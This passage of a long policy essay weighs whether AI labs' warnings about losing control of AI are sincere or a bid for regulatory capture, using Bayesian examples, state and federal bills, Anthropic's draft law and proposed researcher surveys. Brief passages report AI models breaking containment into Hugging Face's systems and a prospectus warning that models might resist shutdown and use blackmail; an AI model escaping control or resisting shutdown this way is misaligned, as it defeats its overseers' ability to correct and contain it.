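Whether the objection succeeds depends on the rule. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems, which is close to the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. But if the $30 million rule above exempted every company with less than $500 million in revenue, only the incumbent would pay. If a new model would bring the incumbent $4 billion a year in profit and the entrant $4 million, a compulsory three-month pause would cost them $1 billion and $1 million, which for each is a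 quarter of a year's profit from the model.

Governments don't always favour the largest firms, either. Stigler found that when the US limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. So the first premise has to be checked for each bill the labs support, and their lobbying record is mixed.

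Some critics think the warnings help the labs by preventing regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that in 2023 politicians were considering rules on discrimination and deepfakes that could have cut the companies' profits, and that talk of extinction diverted them. He notes that in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the labs' language about extinction and then praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Kokotajlo, who is much more worried about AI, also suspects that the labs' recent calls for caution are a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will.

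This is hard to combine with Ng's and Sacks's version. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a company could want weak rules on discrimination and expensive ones on frontier models. But if critics count both new regulation and its absence as signs of capture, almost nothing a government does could be evidence against their claim.

### Do the labs know, and is that why they warn?

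The second premise is plausible for executives. In May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony, someone leaked a memo attributed to a Google researcher who argued that open-source models were "quietly eating our lunch". So people in the industry were thinking about competition from open-source models when their leaders asked for rules. For the objection to succeed, however, executives must also have expected the rules to help them on balance. Anthropic has told investors that a strong regulatory response could hurt its business, and alarm that leads to a pause could cost an executive more than a favourable law would earn.

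Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the third premise by pointing out that lab leaders were worried before they had labs. He cites the record of an October 2013 strategy discussion about superintelligence, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

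These records are good evidence that neither man invented the concern to win regulation. They are weaker evidence of why their companies are publicising it now, since people can hold a belief for years and mention it more often once it becomes useful. Alexander calls the corporate-plot stories "clearly false", which is too strong if the alleged plot is only to voice a sincere concern when it is convenient. Altman's timing doesn't fit a simple capture story, though, because in November 2023, when OpenAI had far more to protect than in 2015, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct.

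Many heads of large technology companies have dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Donald Trump in September 2026 that he agreed there had been excessive alarm. If alarm reliably protected big companies, we would expect more of their leaders to have voiced it.

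Critics can answer that these companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably sell fewer if governments slowed those developers down. Meta has released models for anyone to download, so it could lose from the rules that Ng feared. This is a fair answer, but it means readers should be suspicious of reassurance from Nvidia and Meta for the same reason they are suspicious of warnings from Anthropic.

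Microsoft fits the critics' argument less well. Its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing in 2023, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that June that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. A company can apparently ask for licensing without its chief executive expressing fear of AI, so a wish for regulation doesn't fully explain why other labs' leaders talk about extinction.

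Industry leaders' conduct also raises doubts about their warnings. Kayser-Bril points out that in March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them stopped. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. This argument is weaker against a leader who expects a less careful competitor to carry on without her. The labs have also begun to slow down a little. Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI has paused training of its most advanced models. These delays are a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than shutting down.

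### How much is an interested warning worth?

If the first three premises are true, a critic might conclude that the speaker is insincere, that her warning is weak evidence, or that the risk is small. People often treat these as the same conclusion, but each needs different support.

Insincerity is the hardest to establish, because someone who stands to gain from regulation can still be afraid. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied his theory to Altman's testimony. He wrote that Altman's moral appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but that OpenAI could still profit from a sheltered market.

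We can work out the effect on the evidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a reader should assign to a danger (D) after hearing a warning (W):

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given not D) × P(not D)]

Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI if the labs carry on as they are. She believes that a lab would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. After a warning, her probability is:

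0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%

Now suppose she learns that the lab would profit from alarm, and decides that it would issue a warning with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. The same calculation gives 0.09 ÷ 0.81, or about 11%, so the warning barely changes her original estimate. If she can't tell which kind of lab it is and considers both equally likely, she should average 0.3 and 0.8 to get 0.55, which gives about 15%.

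The table adds three more invented cases.

| The speaker's situation | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Reader's belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from alarm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Warns regardless of the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Loses money from alarm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Hides real dangers and advertises imaginary ones | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% |

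Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, then hears a warning from a speaker who would give it whether or not that were true. Her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if the warning is more likely when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. A successful capture objection therefore removes the warning as evidence of danger, but is not itself evidence that AI is safe. If the reader's 10% came from published experiments, an executive's financial motive gives her no reason to lower it, because it doesn't make those experiments less alarming.

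A critic could try to defend the last row by citing Kayser-Bril's observation that the nuclear industry, which did face a risk of catastrophe, always minimised it. Perhaps companies with truly dangerous products tend to keep quiet, and only companies with safe ones boast about the danger. But that claim about how companies behave doesn't follow from the capture theory. The nuclear industry is also a poor comparison for AI labs, since its leaders hadn't generally founded their companies after years of worrying about meltdowns.

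Sacks doesn't draw this conclusion himself. In May 2025 he said that AI growing beyond our control was a legitimate thing to worry about, but that people were hyping it to a level "there's simply no evidence for", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). To support the second half of that claim, he would need to discuss the evidence about AI systems, because Anthropic's motives can't settle it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though sceptical of the doomsayers, complains that arguments about corporate conspiracies have crowded out careful study of how a catastrophe could happen.

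The objection also has much less force against a researcher's survey answer than against an executive's speech, because the survey answer has almost no effect on legislation. Regulation therefore gives little reason to raise her 0.3, though her employer's culture or her own motivated beliefs could still make her answer less reliable. A researcher whose shares would fall if the public took her seriously may belong in the fourth row.

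### Can outside scientists replace the labs' testimony?

A reader who distrusts the labs can ask people who don't work for them, and if a disinterested witness agrees with a lab's warning, the lab's own testimony adds little. For example, a reader who starts at 10% and discounts the lab's warning might move only to 11%. If she then hears the same warning from an independent scientist, who would give it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, she should move to about 27%. She would have reached 25% from the scientist's warning alone.

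Alexander argues that such witnesses are plentiful. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

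These witnesses may not be independent of the labs or of each other. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but thinks their sincerity gives no one else a reason to believe them. He points out that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with a strong presence in Silicon Valley. If the same few essays persuaded a lab researcher and a professor, the professor's warning adds little evidence to the researcher's. Likewise, a petition with a thousand signatures may reflect far fewer than a thousand separate judgements.

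In Bayesian terms, Karpf's argument raises the probability of a warning when there is no danger, without appealing to money. A sincere but mistaken community would issue warnings just as a cynical one would. This makes his argument a better objection than regulatory capture to the testimony of someone like Coxon, who gave up his shares. It is weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who were leading figures in mainstream AI research long before they became campaigners.

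### Sincere people can serve capture too

Even if every lab leader is sincere, the rules they ask for could entrench their companies. Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023, without accusing anyone of lying, that the industry leaders who had signed a statement about extinction were proposing measures that would "further cement their power". They said we should be wary of people who want to profit from creating a danger and also be trusted to control it. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, likewise considers it a more immediate danger to let the people building AI decide how they are governed.

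In a review of capture theory, the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that alliances between bootleggers and Baptists needn't be cynical. In Yandle's story the two groups are different people, but at a frontier lab the same researcher can be afraid of the technology and own shares that would rise if a licensing law passed. Neither her sincerity nor her shares can show whether the law is a good one, so someone has to examine what it requires, what it costs a small company and whether it would reduce the danger.

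People who believe the warnings about loss of control have the most reason to consider regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation against extinction risk hadn't thought much about how capture could undermine their goal. For example, a licensing agency that depended on the largest labs for staff and technical advice might approve a dangerous model that a more independent regulator would have stopped. The companies the agency protected from competition would also be the ones training the most powerful systems.

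## Do the companies' policy demands fit the capture account?

The companies' policy demands only partly fit the capture account. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed measures that would hurt some competitors, most clearly Chinese ones. But the safety laws they have supported mostly exempt small companies, and the two companies have often resisted rules that would restrict them, as almost any company would.

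### What each account predicts

If the labs warn about loss of control in order to capture regulation, they should support rules that burden new companies or open-weight models (which anyone may download) and resist rules that restrict themselves. If they are sincerely worried, they should support binding rules even when these cost them a lot. A company that is neither worried nor trying to use the law against its rivals should oppose most rules out of ordinary self-interest.

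These predictions overlap. A company would resist strict rules on itself under both the capture account and ordinary self-interest, and it might ask for licensing because of either capture or sincere concern. Positions that only one account predicts are the most informative, such as support for a rule that would cost the company more than its rivals.

We also have to ask what would happen without the company's proposal. A company that would prefer no rules may propose a weak national law if it expects strict state laws.

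### What OpenAI asked for

When Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI systems, he said he didn't want to slow down small startups or open-source projects. An OpenAI essay that month likewise proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. The proposal would have spared most small companies but still protected OpenAI from a startup trying to catch up with it, so it fits both capture and sincere concern.

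Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. That would have left more of the legal duties to businesses that used the models for sensitive purposes, such as hiring. OpenAI's direct competitors would have got the same relief, so ordinary self-interest explains the lobbying better than a plan to hurt them. The lobbying doesn't show that Altman's testimony was insincere, because someone can fear future systems without thinking GPT-3 was dangerous.

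California's SB 1047 tested the labs' support for binding rules. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that these companies wanted expensive safety rules to keep out competitors.

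Anthropic first asked California's legislators to amend the bill to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. After the legislators made several changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's position looks like sincere concern mixed with ordinary self-interest, since the company was willing to accept a binding law but first tried to make it less demanding.

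Anthropic gave clearer support to SB 53, a milder law that California passed in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law added less to its costs than to those of a rival without one. Salop and Scheffman described this kind of advantage, though here it is small, and a sincere company would also adopt a precaution first and then ask for a law requiring it of everyone. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Both companies welcomed New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, when the governor signed it in December 2025, but they also called for a national standard.

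### One national rule, or none

Altman has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI* (Duffy, 2025) describes similar language in a draft White House executive order. A company with customers in 50 states has an ordinary reason to want one set of rules. But the draft proposed national rules that were "minimally burdensome", so states would have lost power to regulate AI while the federal government added few rules of its own.

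The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, makes the same case, and its lobbying looks like ordinary self-interest. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

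The companies are similarly split in their political spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman gave his money as an individual, so his donation is weaker evidence of his company's policy than Anthropic's donation is of its own.

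Meta put $65 million into politics and later took back $25 million, or 38%, according to a post by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Meta may have suddenly come to support regulation, or it may have decided that its spending was turning people against it.

Federal lobbying disclosures are less helpful. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. But while companies must list the bills they lobbied on, they don't have to say whether they wanted them to pass.

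### Who the laws exempt

Most of the proposals don't fit the simplest capture story, in which every developer has to pay for the same audits and the small ones go bankrupt. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A House discussion draft from June 2026 used the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

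Anthropic itself proposed something close to this in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A company trying to crush startups wouldn't propose thresholds that exempt most of them.

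Thresholds don't remove every advantage for the largest labs. Suppose complying costs $30 million a year. A company that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would add $20 million in revenue but $30 million in costs, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a bigger lab. Fines can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies above the threshold. The June draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, which is 73% of a day's revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so the same fine would be about 0.5% of its daily revenue.

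The bill that grew out of the June draft, the FRONTIER Act, draws the line differently. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), so it could include a well-funded startup that had no revenue yet. We can roughly estimate what crossing that line costs:

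training cost = operations ÷ (operations per chip per hour) × price per chip-hour

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, training a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) × $2, or about $140 million. Few startups can spend that much on one model today, but more will reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks has complained that a lower threshold could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. His complaint is reasonable, but it concerns where to set the threshold. At the current level, the capture account explains little of the bill.

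Small companies could still suffer indirectly. Many build products on open-weight models from larger developers, who might stop releasing these models if a law made developers responsible for what others did with them.

### Chinese open-weight models

The capture account better fits the companies' demands about competition from China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a July 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their rivalry, were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI also reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese models are cheaper than the American labs' products, and Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind.

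Restrictions on Chinese developers would therefore mostly burden companies that threaten the labs' profits. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the labs' timing was "very suspicious". But she also thinks the labs have real safety concerns, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held".

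People worried about loss of control have their own reason to dislike open-weight models, because the developer can't correct or switch off copies that others have downloaded. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. But these concerns apply to American models too, so a demand to restrict only Chinese ones would fit commercial or patriotic motives better than fear of losing control. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, so it apparently doesn't consider all open-weight models too dangerous.

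### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing of the most powerful models. Amodei also urged the industry to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

Von Thun warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". A joint pause could benefit them even if none of them were worried about loss of control. Suppose a three-month pause saves a lab $2 billion in training costs but delays $1 billion in profit. If the lab pauses alone, it also loses $5 billion to competitors, so it ends up $4 billion worse off. If everyone pauses, it loses nothing to competitors and ends up $1 billion better off.

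Anthropic would probably save much less than this example assumes. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those deals. It could use the idle chips to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for them. A slowdown would also delay recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic would use its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz, based on his reading of its prospectus, considers this Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

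He also found that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, the company's commitment to slowing down depends on the rest of the industry joining in. That condition is weak evidence about its motives, because a sincere lab might set it to keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead, and a lab that cared only about profit would set it to avoid losing customers. Commercial motives don't explain support for a slowdown that bound only American labs, since their Chinese competitors would gain the most.

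The labs' preferences about who checks their work are more revealing. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that already tests some models. He told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the center, and were instead promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors. Stosz now works for an organisation that evaluates models, so he has an interest in how the government and the labs divide this work. But if the labs wanted strong outside checks, they could have asked the government to expand the center.

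### Anthropic's draft law

The most detailed evidence of what any lab wants is a draft federal bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed it had been circulating the text among lawmakers. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

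He also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and others were much angrier. Their main complaint was about how hard it would be for the government to stop a dangerous model. The accounts by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and by the podcast host Rob Wiblin together describe the process:

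1. The Commerce Secretary must make a detailed case that a model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. The Secretary must take the case to one federal court in Washington and show that nothing less restrictive would work.
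4. The judge decides without deferring to the Secretary or the outside evaluators, and must consider how a stop order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
5. The order expires after 45 days, and the government must prove the whole case again to renew it.

Keeping a model off the market for a year would take nine orders. Wiblin points out that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year might not justify an order, because the draft requires the risk to be "present or impending". That is a serious flaw in a law about loss of control, since by the time the danger is obviously imminent it may be too late to stop it.

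The evaluators would be a weak check as well. They could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on what they found. A lab that disliked an evaluator's report could presumably hire a more lenient one next time. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations and incident reports, overriding most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have done much the same. But Anthropic's text also says states would lose the power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim takes this to mean that states couldn't suspend models for that reason. Wiblin noticed that the clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under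 the bill as written. He thinks the drafters meant to take it away.

### Was Anthropic protecting itself?

The best argument against Anthropic's draft bill is the company's earlier standard. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Bores, who pointed out that Anthropic's June framework opposed overriding state law unless federal rules at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. A company can compromise to get a bill passed, but Anthropic offered this compromise before anyone had publicly asked for it.

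The draft fits the capture account poorly in one respect, because lenient audits and stop orders that are hard to obtain would help OpenAI as much as Anthropic. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should want strict audits that it expects to pass more easily than they do. But a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws still serves the regulated companies, so critics can fairly call it capture in the broader sense. Ordinary self-interest explains the draft equally well, since the alternative was probably more state laws rather than no regulation.

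Anthropic may also have feared the Trump administration, which banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock suggested that even people who took safety seriously might limit the government's power to shut down models if they expected a hostile president to abuse it. This seems a plausible part of the explanation.

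But distrust of the president doesn't explain why the draft would also limit the states. As Wiblin argues, a company with that concern could have left more power with California, or let state attorneys general bring cases to the same federal court. In 2024, before any of its fights with the second Trump administration, Anthropic also asked California to narrow the state's powers to act before harm occurred. The company seems to have long wanted to keep governments from intervening early, whether because it fears they would make mistakes or because early intervention would cost it money.

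### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on 18 October as an early attempt to put the company's June framework into legal language. He said it didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new to write into a bill. He conceded that the wording on state law wasn't precise enough and promised that Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

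Cimino said that courts should guard against abuse of stop orders but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use them. He said the draft had copied its damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The company would also look for ways to stop labs from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

Cimino could point to some improvements on earlier proposals. Under the draft, a court could stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic of the draft, called this a big improvement. Labs would also have to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The draft would have required a report of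 such a break-in, even though the damage alone wouldn't have allowed a court to issue a stop order.

Both provisions would burden Anthropic, and an internal-use ban could burden it heavily if it relies on its own models to build new ones. They fit sincere concern better than anything else in the draft does. But Cimino didn't promise to let states halt models themselves, and Wiblin thinks this is the real disagreement. Amodei later said Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but he attributed the trouble to communication.

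The labs' response to the next version of the FRONTIER Act may show more clearly what they want. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for recursive self-improvement. It would therefore bind Anthropic in the area its business plan depends on. Supporting the new version would be good evidence of sincere concern, while lobbying to weaken the audits would suggest that commercial interests had outweighed it.

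### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's share prospectus warned that AI models might "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to keep themselves running, according to CBS News. Anthropic devoted 28% of the filing to risks, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted at most 15% of its own, based on page counts from Boston 25 News.

Companies have to disclose risks to investors, so these warnings are weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. A lab would have a legal reason to mention catastrophe whether its leaders put the chance at 1% or 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a draft of the extinction warning before the filing came out, assuming the lawyers would have to address the risk somehow.

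OpenAI's filing can't yet be used for comparison because the company submitted it confidentially in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

### How the positions compare

| Position | Who would bear the cost | Which account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposes licences for the most capable models (2023) | Developers at or near the frontier, including OpenAI | Capture or sincere concern |
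| OpenAI seeks lighter EU rules for general-purpose models (2022) | Businesses that use the models for sensitive purposes | Ordinary self-interest |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 (2024) | The public, if the bill would have reduced the danger | Ordinary self-interest |
| Anthropic cautiously supports a narrower SB 1047 (2024) | Large developers, including Anthropic | Sincere concern, with some self-interest |
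| Anthropic endorses SB 53 (2025) | Large developers, especially any without a safety framework | Sincere concern or mild capture |
| Both labs warn about Chinese open-weight models (2026) | Chinese developers and their customers, if restrictions follow | Capture or sincere concern |
| Both labs' leaders call for safety rules and caution (2026) | All frontier labs, if the rules apply equally | Sincere concern or capture |
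| Anthropic's framework exempts smaller developers (2026) | Large developers, including Anthropic | Sincere concern |
| Anthropic's draft limits stop orders and state laws (2026) | The public, if a dangerous model stays in use | Ordinary self-interest or capture |
| Anthropic's draft allows a ban on internal use (2026) | Large developers, including Anthropic | Sincere concern |
| Anthropic warns investors about catastrophe (2026) | Almost nobody | All three |

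Some positions in the table matter much more than others, so counting rows wouldn't settle which account is right. The limits on stop orders deserve more weight than the endorsement of SB 53 because they concern whether anyone could stop a lab from training a dangerous model. The table also lists OpenAI and Anthropic together, although Anthropic has accepted more state regulation than OpenAI. But Anthropic's draft shows that it too wants to limit the government's power to stop a lab.

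### What a company's position says about its researchers

A lab's policy positions come from a fairly small group of executives, lawyers and lobbyists, so they are weak evidence of what its researchers believe. Anthropic shared its draft bill with a small number of congressional offices, and Wiblin complains that doing this privately made it hard for employees to object. The policy team could have written the same bill whether the average researcher there put the risk of losing control at 5% or 30%.

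Lobbyists also ask for what they think they can get. Cimino said that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. A team that privately wanted much stricter rules might therefore offer to override state laws in order to win those members' votes.

People at the same lab can also want different laws. OpenAI's president has paid for campaigns against strict state AI rules, while employees of AI companies have signed a petition to slow development. Coxon's resignation gave the labs a chance to advertise their caution, but he had called for a pause. The companies, by contrast, seemed to the Associated Press to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

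Wiblin has urged Anthropic's staff to tell the company that the draft bill is a bad proposal. Public objections from researchers would be better evidence of their beliefs than the bill is, but silence wouldn't show that they agreed with it. Some may have objected privately, and others may never have read it.

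## Which survey questions could separate motivated from evidence-driven concern?

If researchers won't discuss their lab's policies in public, a survey could ask them privately about their views and their financial holdings. Suppose it found that researchers with most of their wealth in their employer's shares put the risk of losing control at 10%, while colleagues with no shares put it at 20%. That finding would add to what is known today, but selection or inside information could still explain the difference.

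A better survey would include questions that biased and unbiased researchers should answer differently. There are at least six ways to write such questions. A few surveys have included parts of these approaches, but nobody appears to have used any of the six on AI researchers while also recording their financial holdings.

All six need a measure of financial stake. A sensible one is S, the fraction of a household's wealth that depends on the employer's shares. Kokotajlo's S was probably at least 0.85 when he left OpenAI. The survey should also ask respondents whether they think alarm about AI would raise or lower the value of their shares. If half of the shareholders expected alarm to help and exaggerated their concern by 5 points, and the other half expected it to hurt and understated their concern by 5, the average effect of owning shares would be zero.

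### Choosing between policies

In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, and their answers show how much each feature matters to them. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out the statistics that political scientists now use to analyze these experiments.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment on 14,239 members of the public in seven countries. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. A short search found no such experiment on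 AI researchers, so what follows is a proposal.

The survey would show each researcher a series of policies. It would vary how much each policy reduces the risk of losing control, and whether it costs the researcher's employer less than its rivals, the same or more. The analysis would then fit this equation:

support = a + b₁R + b₂A + b₃S + b₄(A × S)

Support is a rating from 0 to 100, and R is the reduction in risk in percentage points. A is 1 if the policy gives the employer an advantage over its rivals, 0 if it treats them equally, and −1 if it puts the employer at a disadvantage. If concern is evidence-driven, b₁ should be positive, since worried people should want less risk, and b₄ should be zero. If shareholders want regulation that enriches them, b₄ should be positive.

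Suppose b₁ is 6, b₂ is 2 and b₄ is 10. An advantage for the employer then adds 2 points to the support of a researcher with no shares, and 2 + 10 × 0.8 = 10 points to the support of a researcher whose S is 0.8. Cutting the risk by about 1.7 percentage points would also add 10 points, so the second researcher would accept up to that much extra risk in exchange for a law that hurts her employer's rivals.

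A positive b₂ would do little to separate motivated from evidence-driven concern, because an employee may sincerely think that her lab is more careful than its rivals and that everyone is safer if it stays ahead. The test is therefore whether the advantage matters more to people with more shares.

The main weakness is that labs don't assign shares at random. Someone who joined a lab years ago because she trusted it probably has more faith in it and more shares than someone who joined last month. The survey could compare people who joined in the same year. It could also look at researchers like Coxon, who kept OpenAI shares after he left for Anthropic. If such people favour rules that help the company they left, loyalty is an unlikely explanation.

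A positive b₄ also wouldn't show whether respondents believed what they wrote. To find out, the survey team could send legislators the results from a random half of the respondents, and tell everyone beforehand which half they are in. Strategic answers should favour the employer more when legislators will see them, while sincere answers should stay about the same.

This design needs relatively few people because each can rate many policies. Suppose 200 researchers each rate ten policies, the three values of A are equally common, S has a standard deviation of 0.3, and ratings typically differ from the equation's prediction by 25 points. The margin of error on b₄ would then be about 4.5, small enough to detect a value of 10. The real margin would be somewhat wider because one person's ten ratings aren't independent.

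Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers to imagine working at a tech company and coming to believe that its largest model could feel things. Respondents were randomly given different information about the company's safeguards against the model's suffering. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for the project was −0.60 among those told that there were no safeguards, 0.54 among those told that there were some, and 0.52 among those told nothing. Many in the last group may therefore have assumed that safeguards existed. The questions in a policy experiment should specify who would gain from each policy, because respondents may otherwise make their own assumptions.

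### Reacting to good and bad news

People who want to believe something may be slower to accept evidence against it. Eil and Rao tested this in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011) by telling participants how they compared with others in intelligence and looks. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news and less closely after bad news, although later experiments haven't always found this difference.

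A survey of AI researchers could ask for the probability of losing control, show a random half of them good news and the other half equally strong bad news, and then ask again. The strength of a piece of news is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the news would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Bayes' rule then gives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

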